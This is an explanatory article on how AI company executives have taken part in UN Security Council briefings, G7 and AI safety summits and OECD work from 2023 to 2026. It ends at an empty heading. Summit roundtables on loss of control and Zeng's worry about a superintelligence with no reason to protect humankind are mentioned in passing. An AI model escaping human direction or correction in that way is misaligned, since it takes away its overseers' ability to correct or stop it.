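# AI company representatives in intergovernmental forums on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

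## Where companies stand in meetings of states

Since July 2023, representatives of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have spoken at intergovernmental meetings. They have briefed the United Nations Security Council, attended summits on AI safety, reported on their own conduct through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and met the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. On 23 September 2026, executives of three AI companies briefed the Security Council at a single meeting, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

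An intergovernmental forum is a body or recurring meeting whose members are governments. Some, such as the UN, are based on a treaty, while others, such as the G7, continue mostly by custom. Outsiders may speak in many of these forums, but only members vote or join the consensus that often replaces a vote. This is partly because states make international law by consenting to it, and a state that accepts an obligation can pass laws and send inspectors to enforce it at home. A company has neither power and is itself subject to the laws of the countries where it works. Another reason is accountability, since a minister speaks for a country and its population, while a chief executive answers to a board and investors.

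### Why governments wanted the companies present

Private laboratories developed frontier AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear reactors and space rockets and employed the people who understood them. António Guterres, then the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in July 2023 that the private sector's leading role in AI had few parallels in other strategic technologies, and that governments suffered from "a huge skills gap". The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an account consistent with that of Guterres, who had no AI models to sell. Clark said that private firms held the computers, data and capital needed to build such systems, and that they had an "information advantage" over governments because nobody had settled how to test the systems.

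Private companies held most of the models, computing power and test results. An official who wanted to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon had to ask the company that made it for access or rely on the company's own account. University scientists could explain the general principles, but most could not examine an unreleased model either.

The companies were best placed to explain the technology, but they also stood to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what governments did with the explanation. Before the July 2023 meeting, Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador to the UN, circulated a background paper, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023). It cited a Bloomberg forecast that the market for generative AI would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion by 2032.

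This account mainly concerns a few companies. OpenAI, a San Francisco company whose chief executive is Sam Altman, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei leads the company, which makes the Claude models. Google develops its Gemini models in a division called Google DeepMind. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells AI through its cloud business. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became prominent in AI by releasing models that anyone could download. Hugging Face, which Clément Delangue co-founded and leads, runs a website where developers share such models. DeepSeek is a Chinese laboratory whose models are also free to download.

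### Witness, interested party, party to a commitment

A company can address governments in three capacities. As an *expert witness*, it supplies facts that governments cannot easily get for themselves, such as what a model did in a safety test. As an *interested party*, it argues for or against measures that would affect its business, such as a licensing rule or an exemption from one. As a *party to a commitment*, it promises to do something, usually through a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law or treaty enforces.

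Company representatives testify, lobby and make promises, and listeners need to treat each differently. They can check a factual claim if they have the data, and they can discount an argument once they know who profits from it. They can judge a promise only later, by what the company does. But speakers rarely keep the roles apart. Within a minute, an executive might tell ministers that the next model could help someone build a weapon (testimony), that governments should therefore require tests (lobbying), and that the company will run such tests regardless (a promise).

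The forums where AI companies speak differ a good deal, but none has rules as strict as those for expert witnesses in an English civil trial. There, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client who pays, and the other side may cross-examine the expert.

| Forum | Members | Company's status | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Fifteen states, five of them permanent | Briefer, at the Council's invitation | Council decisions bind UN members; a briefing binds nobody |
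| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | Guest of the host government | None in law |
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites | Guest; sometimes signatory of a separate company pledge | None in law |
| OECD | Nearly forty mostly rich countries | Consultative role through Business at OECD | Formal decisions bind members; recommendations do not |
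| UN multistakeholder meetings | No fixed membership; governments attend alongside companies, scholars and campaigners | Participant | None in law |

### The Security Council and Rule 39

The Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. Its five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, can each veto a resolution. Ten elected members serve two-year terms and have no veto. The presidency rotates monthly in English alphabetical order, and the president usually adds events on subjects that its country considers important, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. AI reached the Council this way. The United Kingdom called the first formal meeting on it in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according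 to the organisation's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea followed in September 2025 and France in September 2026.

A company executive speaks at a UN Security Council meeting as a briefer, someone who is not a member's delegate and whom the Council invites to inform it before its members speak. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure allows it to invite UN officials, or anyone else it "considers competent for the purpose", to inform it or help it in some other way. Competence is the only criterion. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws stress this in *Council's fourth ever vote under Rule 39 rejects a briefer* (2023), an update to their standard guide to the Council's procedure, and add that announcing a speaker's affiliation is a political choice and not a legal requirement.

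In practice the president proposes the speakers, and the invitation stands if nobody objects, but the decision belongs to the Council as a whole (Sievers and Daws, 2020, *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer*). Any member can ask for a vote, and the invitation then needs nine of the fifteen votes. No veto applies because the question is procedural, so a single member cannot keep a company out, but seven abstentions are enough to do so.

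Up to March 2023 the Council had refused proposed briefers in this way four times. In 1981 the speaker came from a Namibian party alliance, and in 2018 and 2023 from separatist bodies in eastern Ukraine. Those three disputes were about recognising a contested authority. In 2020 the Council refused José Bustani, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, whom Russia had proposed while it held the Council presidency. Three members voted to invite him, six voted against and six abstained. The objectors said that Bustani had left the post many years before the inspectorate took up the Syrian case under discussion. None of the four disputes was about a speaker's financial interest.

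A company executive had already addressed the UN Security Council in April 2004, when it invited Heinrich von Pierer, chief executive of the German engineering firm Siemens, under the same rule and without objection. He told members that businesses need reasonable security and basic law and order before they invest in countries in conflict (UN News, *Security Council explores ways that business plays good and bad role*, 2004). Siemens' interest in the subject was open and rather simple, because it was an investor describing what investors want. An AI company that briefs the Council, by contrast, describes dangers in its own product, and Council members have far less experience of their own to check the account against.

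The UN Security Council does not ask briefers to declare their interests. Its current working methods are set out in the *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024). The section on briefings covers length, written summaries, video links and the safety of speakers who may face reprisals, and in it members note the value of hearing "a variety of briefers". It does not require speakers to disclose shareholdings, government contracts or lobbying on the matter at hand. In July 2023, members knew Clark's employer because the chair introduced him as a co-founder of Anthropic.

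By contrast, there are conflict-of-interest rules for states. The Security Council's president may step aside when an issue directly concerns the president's own country, and the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on it. But members have stopped following the second rule, and the last such abstention was in June 1960, according to Security Council Report. A disclosure rule for briefers would therefore not necessarily change much.

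Questioning of the invited speakers is also weak. At a public briefing they speak first, with a suggested limit of fifteen minutes each, and Council members then deliver statements, most of which their staff have prepared in advance. A member may include a question, but the procedure does not require an answer. The July 2023 meeting lasted a little over two hours. After the last member spoke, the chair thanked "our technical experts" and closed the meeting without letting the briefers speak again. The Council's working methods encourage briefers to answer questions directly in closed consultations, but these are separate from the public briefings, and the outsiders who brief there are normally UN officials.

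A briefer has no formal role in drafting or adopting the text either. One or more members draft a resolution, all fifteen negotiate it, and it passes with nine votes and no veto. A statement by the president needs consensus. Many briefings lead to no text. An outsider's words carry more weight in the proceedings only if a state adopts them. In 2020, after losing the vote on letting Bustani speak, the Russian representative read out Bustani's intended remarks as part of Russia's own statement.

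The Security Council's presidency has most of the power over who speaks at a meeting. In 2023, Britain chose Clark and a Chinese academic, Yi Zeng, to brief alongside Guterres. For South Korea's debate two years later, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, but no company representatives. In 2026, the day before France's meeting, a French official named Bengio and three company executives, Altman, Amodei and Delangue, as the speakers, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

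That same day, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek would also brief the Council. After the meeting, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, named the four invited speakers, and DeepSeek was not among them. Rule 39 does not require a president to explain such an absence, but it matters because a Council that hears only American firms learns about the risks as American firms see them.

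Members can also avoid the formal procedure by hosting an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering named after the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992. One or more Council members host the meeting and invite whom they like without the full Council's agreement, and nobody keeps an official written record. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on AI and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea held one on trustworthy AI in April 2025.

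### Guests of the G7 and the AI summits

The G7 has no charter, no permanent secretariat and no equivalent of the Security Council's Rule 39. One member holds the presidency for a year, hosts the leaders' summit and decides which outsiders to invite. A chief executive who attends is the host's personal guest. No standing rule requires guests to declare interests or limits what the leaders may ask them. A closed session can therefore bring sharper questions than a Security Council meeting, but the public gets no transcript of the answers. Officials known as sherpas negotiate the leaders' statements. Companies can lobby the sherpas beforehand, but executives who attend the summit have no right to amend a draft. The seven countries' business federations also submit joint recommendations through a group called the B7. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the Security Council presidency that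 September, and company chiefs appeared before both bodies while it presided.

The AI summits work in much the same way on a larger scale. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes it as part of a wider British campaign on AI risk that also included the Security Council meeting that July. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each host sets the guest list, the programme and the amount of discussion between ministers and executives. No common rule covers disclosure or questioning, so both depend on the host's arrangements.

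Only governments issue a summit's declaration, but companies have sometimes signed a separate document. A company that signs a pledge has some control over its wording, which no briefer has over a Security Council resolution. Signing also gives outsiders a public commitment they can later hold the company to.

### A standing seat at the OECD

The OECD compares its members' economic policies and writes standards for them, including AI principles that governments adopted in 2019. Business has a permanent channel there through Business at OECD, a group of national business and employers' federations that dates from 1962 and has a recognised consultative role. Trade unions have a parallel committee. The federations choose their own representatives, so no host government selects a favourite company. Representatives do not have to declare their individual interests before speaking for business,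 but it is clear that they are not neutral experts. Government delegates can question them in committee and again at the next meeting, which a one-off briefing does not allow.

Business at OECD can also comment on draft standards before governments adopt them. It has no vote, and member governments can ignore its comments. But commenting on a draft is a far more direct way to influence a text than speaking to the Security Council for fifteen minutes, and it gets a small fraction of the press coverage. Television coverage of chief executives is therefore probably a poor measure of corporate influence.

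### Multistakeholder meetings at the UN

"Multistakeholder" is the UN's word for meetings in which companies, scholars and campaigning groups take part alongside governments. The AI for Good summits are the longest-running example in this field. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, hosts them and arranges the programme. Speakers usually disclose only who employs them, and the moderator decides whether anyone may question them. These panels seldom negotiate a text, so a company can influence little beyond the mood among participants and the organisers' summary. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026, is open to all member states and has given governments outside the leading AI powers a larger role.

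Governments disagree about how far companies should take part in meetings of states. Guterres argued in 2023 that any global approach to AI should "integrate the private sector, civil society, independent scientists" and others driving the technology. In September 2026, three company chiefs addressed a Security Council meeting. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, then told the meeting that states should decide on controls at national level and that the dialogue between them must be intergovernmental, as 尚 and 谭 reported.

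## The Security Council's first briefing on AI, July 2023

Russia had raised a related objection three years earlier, on 18 July 2023, when the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said the choice of the Council's chamber for the discussion was "not obvious to us". Earlier that morning, Jack Clark of Anthropic had told the members that governments should not leave AI to companies like his own. Few of the members addressed this point, though most thanked him.

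### Why Britain called the meeting

Britain held the Council's presidency in July 2023 and made a briefing on AI one of its main events. Earlier meetings on related subjects, none of them about AI alone, included one on cybersecurity in June 2021 and one on technology in peacekeeping that August. China, Kenya and Mexico had also organised an informal session on emerging technologies in May 2021, as Security Council Report noted on the eve of the 2023 briefing.

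The meeting fit Britain's domestic AI policy. In March the government had published a white paper that proposed applying existing rules to the use of AI, industry by industry. In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit that met at Bletchley Park in November. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador, said in PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) that his country wanted "a serious discussion" of the opportunities and risks. Reuters wrote in a preview, Inquirer News' *UN Security Council to hold first talks on AI risks* (2023), that Britain had been seeking a global leadership role in AI regulation.

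When reporters asked Ambassador Woodward about the risks, she mentioned unregulated autonomous weapons and an AI in control of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*. Both are matters for governments and their armed forces rather than for a company that sold a chatbot, as Clark's did. But developers' warnings had helped make AI a diplomatic subject. The month before, Guterres had said that the alarm bells over the newest AI were "deafening" and were loudest from its developers, according to the Irish Examiner's *UK to host first UN Security Council meeting on threat of AI*.

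In the concept note she circulated beforehand, Woodward asked the members how they could promote safe and responsible development of AI while seizing its benefits, how the UN could use AI in its own peace operations, and how the Council could better watch for AI making conflicts worse. She did not ask what governments should require of the companies. The note lists "AI frontier risks", including biosecurity, cyberattacks and the design of weapons of mass destruction, but it also describes a good environment for innovation as "a societal imperative". Woodward also wrote that the Council could offer a platform to "civil society experts".

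The two outside speakers changed in the fortnight before the meeting. Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) named Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, as the likely briefers alongside Guterres. By 14 July, Britain's speakers were Clark and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who co-directed a China-UK research centre on AI ethics. Both pairs included a representative of a frontier AI company.

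No member asked for a vote on either invitation. Eight days later the Council refused to hear a civil society speaker under the same rule, at a meeting on threats to international peace. Three members voted in favour and twelve abstained, according to the United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review* (2023).

### Clark's argument

Clark, speaking by video link, opened with his conclusion that governments could not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors". He said they had to build up their own capacity and make the development of AI a shared effort across society. He did not propose taking the work away from companies.

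Clark then described research from ten years earlier, in which DeepMind taught a program to play old video games such as Pong. By 2023, he said, people were using the same techniques to beat military pilots in simulated air combat, steady the plasma in fusion reactors and design parts of computer chips. He expected this kind of progress to continue, and he expected companies, which held the resources, to keep deciding its direction.

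Clark saw two dangers in the systems themselves. One was misuse, since a model that helps a scientist understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon. The other was unpredictability. Developers do not understand how their models work, and Clark compared them to people building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". Users therefore find abilities that the developers never planned, and some faults appear only after release. Clark added that the arrangement was fragile because so few firms were building these systems.

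In the most original part of the speech, Clark compared AI to human labour that customers can trade at computer speed, with a price that keeps falling and abilities that keep growing. He argued that anyone who can make a substitute for workers and sell it around the world gains political influence as well as revenue, and that only companies were making it. He then asked, among other things, who should have access to these artificial experts, who may sell them, and which kinds the world should permit. He called these "huge questions" and did not answer them.

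Clark proposed developing ways to test what AI systems can do, how people could misuse them and where they are unsafe. He noted that people go through tests and trial periods before taking critical jobs in the emergency services or the armed forces, and asked why AI should be different. The European Union, China, the United States and Britain all relied on some form of testing in their plans for AI, he said, but there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems. He warned that without investment in testing, the world risked regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they should restrain.

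### What he left out

Clark said that developers should be accountable but named no penalty. He did not ask for a licensing system, a limit on the size or power of models, a pause in development or a treaty. He also did not say who should run the tests, whether a company would have to hand over an unreleased model, or what should happen to a model that failed. Testing gives a regulator more information, but if the regulator cannot stop a release, the company still decides whether to release the model.

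There is still a good case for starting with tests, because a state cannot license models by how dangerous they are unless somebody can measure the danger, and in July 2023 hardly anyone could do so reliably. Clark went further and said that any failed approach would "start with grand policy ideas" that measurement did not support. He set no deadline for the tests, and companies could keep releasing models in the meantime. The Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group, called the meeting a great start and then asked for a moratorium, which Clark had not mentioned, on developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work).

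Clark also told the Council very little that it could not have read elsewhere. Most of his speech was analysis. Although he was concerned about the companies' information advantage, he gave no results from Anthropic's tests of its own models and did not offer to let any government examine them. He made no promises for the company.

Clark was franker about power in the commentary he published with his prepared text. *AI Safety and Corporate Power* names two central issues for AI in this century: the technology is hard to make safe, and private companies are gaining the political power that comes with developing it. Clark argued that the two problems are linked. If engineers solved safety completely but power over AI remained concentrated, he thought, society might become so unstable that the technical success would not mean much. He acknowledged that some people found this controversial. Many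 people who work on AI policy rank safety first, and one argument for their view is that a system nobody can control endangers everyone, whoever owns it.

Testing helps with the first of his two issues far more than with the second. A model can pass every safety test and still bring its owner the profits and political leverage that worried Clark. He hoped good tests would help keep a balance of power between developers and citizens, and they would give governments better information to bargain with. But measures aimed at the concentration itself, such as competition law or publicly owned computing centres, appear in neither the speech nor the commentary.

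In the official record, Clark calls work on testing "a useful thing", but in his prepared remarks he calls it "the most useful thing". Clark said the whole speech differed from the prepared text by about twenty words, with no real change of substance.

### What Guterres and Zeng proposed

Guterres spoke first and welcomed calls from some member states for a UN body on AI. He gave three models for it: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. These do very different jobs, and he did not choose between them, but he wanted the new body to administer agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". AI executives had also proposed an international body, and Guterres had backed the proposal in June, according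 to Asia Business Outlook's *United Nations to Host First Formal Discussion Regarding AI*. Clark did not mention such a body to the Council.

Guterres was also more specific than Clark about legal measures. He called for a binding agreement by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. He also called for a general principle that people must always keep control of nuclear weapons. As a first step, he was setting up an advisory board on AI, which would report on options for global governance by the end of the year. He expected this to be hard, partly because powerful models were already widely available and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move across borders with hardly a trace.

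Zeng, giving what he called his personal view, said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. Clark did not mention extinction. In the near term, Zeng said, people had found no protection against AI exploiting human weaknesses. In the long term, in his view, nobody had given a superintelligent system a practical reason to protect humankind, and he thought a solution might take decades.

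But he said that current systems process information without understanding it, so nobody should trust them with life-and-death decisions or negotiations between countries. He also objected to chatbots that write "I think", because he said there is no "I" in the model. Clark had just described similar systems as artificial experts that anyone with enough money and data could create. The two accounts are compatible, because a system may do expert work without understanding it, but no Council member asked either man about the difference.

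Zeng suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI for peace and security, where specialists could agree on the science and advise the members. The Council could have done this without waiting for the rest of the UN. In their statements, none of the fifteen members mentioned his proposal or expressly endorsed a new UN agency, though several wanted the UN to lead.

### Whether the Council was the right place

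Polyanskiy argued that Britain had not shown any real connection between AI and international security. He said that the concept note listed technological trends that could apply to any field, and that the world first needed a professional discussion of the risks, which would probably take years. Specialist groups were already discussing autonomous weapons and the security of information technology, and he did not want the Council to duplicate their work. He also said that he had asked a chatbot and that it agreed the connection was somewhat artificial, but the reply he read out began with the statement that AI "can pose certain threats" to peace and then covered cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation.

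Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, accepted that armed forces would use AI and that this would affect security. But he said developers had made AI mostly for civilian use, and he warned the Council not to "overly securitize the topic". He preferred the General Assembly for a long-term discussion because all UN members belong to it. Ghana's ambassador, Harold Agyeman, agreed that the work on principles should not belong to the Security Council alone, since the other members of the UN had "an equal stake" in the result. States that are not permanent members of the Council have a practical reason to prefer the Assembly, where every country has one vote and none has a veto.

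Switzerland, Malta and Albania saw a role for the Council, mainly in watching developments and responding to threats. The United States welcomed further discussion in the Council, including on when it should act against governments or armed groups that misuse AI.

### Companies as partners and as a problem

Only Switzerland cited Clark on a point of substance. Its ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, said that governments, businesses, researchers and civil society needed a common framework, and that Clark had made this very clear. This credited Clark with more than he had said, since his speech was about testing. Albania's Ferit Hoxha made a point similar to Clark's remark about combustion, saying that often not even the engineers who design AI models fully understand how they reach their results. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, likewise spoke of models whose abilities had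 exceeded their makers' understanding and control.

China came closest to Clark's position on testing. Ambassador Zhang Jun wanted more evaluation of AI throughout its life, so that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". This goes beyond measurement because it includes the power to stop AI. Polyanskiy thought developers should regularly assess the risks themselves. No member offered to build the public testing capacity that Clark had asked for.

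The United States treated the companies as partners. Its deputy ambassador, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said that success with new technologies came from working with a range of actors, including technology firms and campaigners. He cited President Biden's meeting with leading AI companies that May and a set of voluntary guidelines for managing risk as examples of American policy. He said nothing about the concentration of power that Clark had described. His strongest warning was that governments must not use AI "to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, said that pioneering companies would need to work with governments, and Japan wanted a wide range of participants to help make the rules.

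Agyeman, speaking for Ghana, said the dialogue had to extend beyond governments because the private sector was leading AI development and so much of the work happened in firms and universities. He wanted to draw on the potential of "the technology giants". He also gave security reasons for involving the companies, including the possibility that terrorist groups in Africa were experimenting with drones. He suggested that states voluntarily notify one another about military AI to keep misunderstandings from turning into conflicts.

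Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, agreed that governments could not keep up with AI and urged them to settle common rules "before it is too late". But he also warned against too much regulation more plainly than any other member, saying that emerging countries needed flexible rules for their own research and innovation to grow.

China and Russia said more than the others about companies' responsibilities. Zhang told leading technology firms to make clear who was responsible for their systems and to avoid developing technologies that could do serious harm. Polyanskiy said that digital technology was concentrating economic power in a shrinking group of "elites and companies", and put the combined wealth of technology billionaires in 2022 at $2.1 trillion. He said that governments had always lagged behind the private sector in regulating digital technology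 and that states should now lead.

Russia sounded much like Anthropic on that last point, but Polyanskiy wanted national governments to regulate AI and rejected any supranational body to oversee it. He also accused American intelligence services of interfering in technology companies and described Meta as extremist. He offered a legally non-binding code of ethics, written by Russian technology firms, as Russia's contribution.

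Nobody asked Clark a question, and no member mentioned Anthropic's commercial interest in the subject. Agyeman thanked Clark and Zeng together for their "expert views". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists them as "Two experts" in its list of UN activity, without distinguishing the company founder from the academic.

### Unequal access and binding rules

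Clark's "narrow set of actors" were companies, and he did not discuss the position of poorer countries. Several members considered inequality between states more pressing. If the US government took a large role in directing the work of American laboratories, that might partly address Clark's complaint, but governments such as those of Mozambique and Ecuador would be no better off.

Gonçalves came closest to connecting the two concerns. He said that data, computing power, electricity and skills are unevenly spread across the world, and that AI could become a source of conflict if it reinforced these differences. He proposed a global digital pact under which advanced countries would share technical knowledge with those at an early stage. He also wanted privacy laws that would bind companies as well as governments.

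Speaking for Mozambique, Gonçalves said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. The UN's press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omits the condition and describes him as noting the "credible evidence" as though it already existed.

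Ecuador's ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, said that ethical principles were "indispensable but not sufficient" and called for a legally binding international framework. He wanted to ban autonomous weapons that people could not sufficiently control. He compared the alignment problem, how to make sure that AI serves people and does not destroy them, to the questions that faced Einstein and Oppenheimer. He also asked for help in closing the digital divide, but he did not discuss AI companies.

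Gabon's delegate, Lilly Stella Ngyema Ndong, was most concerned with what happens after peacekeepers leave. She said AI already helps UN missions detect armed groups and protect aid deliveries, but these benefits may not outlast the missions unless local people have adopted the technology. She wanted states and local populations to learn how manufacturers make and distribute the systems, and she asked the UN to develop a regulatory framework with proper controls.

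China's representative, Zhang, called for developing countries to have equal use of AI and more say in decisions about it, and he accused "certain developed countries" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other nations' progress. Polyanskiy said that 89% of people in Europe had internet access, compared with 25% in low-income countries, and that a smartphone in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa cost more than 40% of an average monthly income. The United Arab Emirates asked for equality in both the design of AI and access to it. Brazil's only mention of existing inequalities was in its opening paragraph, which França Danese then said ChatGPT had written.

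### The press and the formal result

The Associated Press report, carried by ClickOrlando as *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), opens by attributing to Clark the view that the big technology companies cannot be trusted to guarantee the safety of AI. That wording is the agency's paraphrase. Clark told the Council that companies could "earn the trust of the world" if good tests existed, a milder claim and one more hopeful for Anthropic. Zeng used the phrase "cannot be trusted" to describe AI systems.

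The stronger version spread, and *We cannot leave AI safety in hands of tech giants* (2023), a report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, has nearly the same wording. The New York Times was closer to the speech. According to an extract on the website OODA Loop, the newspaper reported that Clark said private companies should not be the sole creators and regulators of AI.

The Associated Press also reported an objection that nobody had raised in the chamber. Sceptics thought regulation might help the richest developers, because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Compulsory testing could have the same effect if it were expensive, and Anthropic was among the firms that could pay for it.

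Reuters gave the company little attention. Its report, published by ThePrint as *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, leads with China's warning about a "runaway horse" and the US warning about repression, covers Russia's doubts, and names Clark only in a list of the briefers. Reuters presented the meeting as a disagreement among the great powers, whereas the first agency focused on a technology executive turning against the industry.

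The meeting had no formal result, and Britain had not sought one. Security Council Report had written in its forecast that "no outcome is anticipated", and its *Status Update since our July Forecast* (2023) recorded only that members had offered contrasting perspectives. According to the United Nations, the Council adopted three resolutions in July, on Yemen, Haiti and the Central African Republic, and issued five press statements. None of these concerned AI, and the Council issued no presidential statements that month.

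## The Bletchley and Seoul summits: companies as parties to commitments

Clark made no promises to the Security Council on Anthropic's behalf in July 2023. On 2 November, at the end of the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England, Anthropic and other developers joined a group of governments in a statement about testing new models before release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to build or release a model if they could not contain its most severe risks.

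### Two days at Bletchley Park

About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom Sunak had appointed to help organise the event, had planned for about 100 ministers, chief executives, academics and campaigners. He said the venue was small and he wanted a focused discussion, UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

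The UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 40 entries for industry. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, the chip designer Nvidia, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. Twenty of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Another 46 entries come under academia and civil society, a fairly loose heading. It includes the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi laboratory that builds its own models and signed the Seoul commitments as a developer six months later.

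On 1 November the guests divided into eight roundtables. Four covered the risks of misuse, unexpected leaps in ability, loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system) and harm to society. The other four covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Zeng Yi, who had briefed the Security Council alongside Clark, chaired the discussion of unexpected leaps. The organisers kept the press out, so the public record consists of short notes from each chair and what participants told reporters.

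The second day had two tracks. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired a session for ministers from all 28 participating countries, including China, who agreed to support a scientific report on AI risks led by Yoshua Bengio. Sunak chaired a smaller session for Britain's close partners and a few developers. Clifford described the arrangement the following week to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which published his evidence as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said the smaller session had its own invitation list, which included nine developers. Seven had already made safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French company that favours open models, and xAI, which Elon Musk runs.

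No companies were parties to the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's best-known document. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it on the first day. It sets out a shared view of frontier AI and its dangers, and it assigns a particularly strong responsibility to developers. Clifford told the MPs that it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations even for the countries.

### Safety policies on request

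Before the summit, Donelan asked leading developers to publish their safety policies under nine headings. One was "responsible capability scaling", which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes as a framework for managing risk as a company makes its models more capable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published their policies by 27 October, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023), and Inflection AI, an American start-up, had also done so by the time of the summit. Clark had chosen his own subject at the Security Council, but here a government set the headings, so readers could at least compare the companies' policies.

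Amodei presented Anthropic's policy at the summit in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. He began by saying that the computing power behind AI was growing eightfold each year, so general improvement was predictable, but nobody could predict when a model would acquire a particular skill, including a dangerous one. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might turn out to have a rocket booster.

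His answer was a set of conditional rules under which Anthropic would test its models at regular intervals as it scaled them up. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, the company would neither release it nor train a more powerful one until it had put specified safeguards in place. Anthropic called the steps AI safety levels and modelled them loosely on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes.

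A specialised chess program would be at level 1, and the chatbots of 2023 were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 when it gave real practical help to someone trying to cause a catastrophe with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would then have to make the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) impossible for criminals and terrorists to steal, and expensive for a state to steal. It would also have to ensure that the released version never gave out the dangerous information, even when leading experts tried to extract it. Amodei admitted that this would take research breakthroughs. Level 4 would cover models that could act on their own at nearly a human level, or that had become the world's main source of some serious security threat. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 rigorously, but promised to do so before any model reached level 3.

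Amodei also said that the policy was a formal directive of Anthropic's board, which answered to a trust whose members had no financial stake in the company. He told the governments present that such policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it", and that he hoped states would turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes.

Amodei went well beyond Clark's speech in July by naming a condition and a consequence. But Anthropic would write and run the tests and decide whether a model had reached the next level, and it had also created the trust that supervised its board. Amodei also wanted rules that managed the risks "without unduly disrupting the benefits", which his company made money from selling.

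Many participants thought company policies were inadequate. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, compared them to "school kids marking their own homework", as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Safety Summit*. She said developers had told the roundtables that they did not know exactly what their products did or whether their precautions were good enough. Some companies wanted more time to test their products before governments regulated, and also wanted to start selling them because only ordinary use could test them properly. Van Huffelen ended the day more convinced that governments had to regulate quickly.

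Donelan's roundtable on what developers should do reached a similar view. According to the notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), company policies are "just the baseline", do not replace government standards and regulation, and should improve within months, not years. But her government had no plans for a law. A week earlier, Sunak had argued that Britain should not rush to regulate something it did not yet fully understand, and should first build the ability to test models, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

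### The statement on testing

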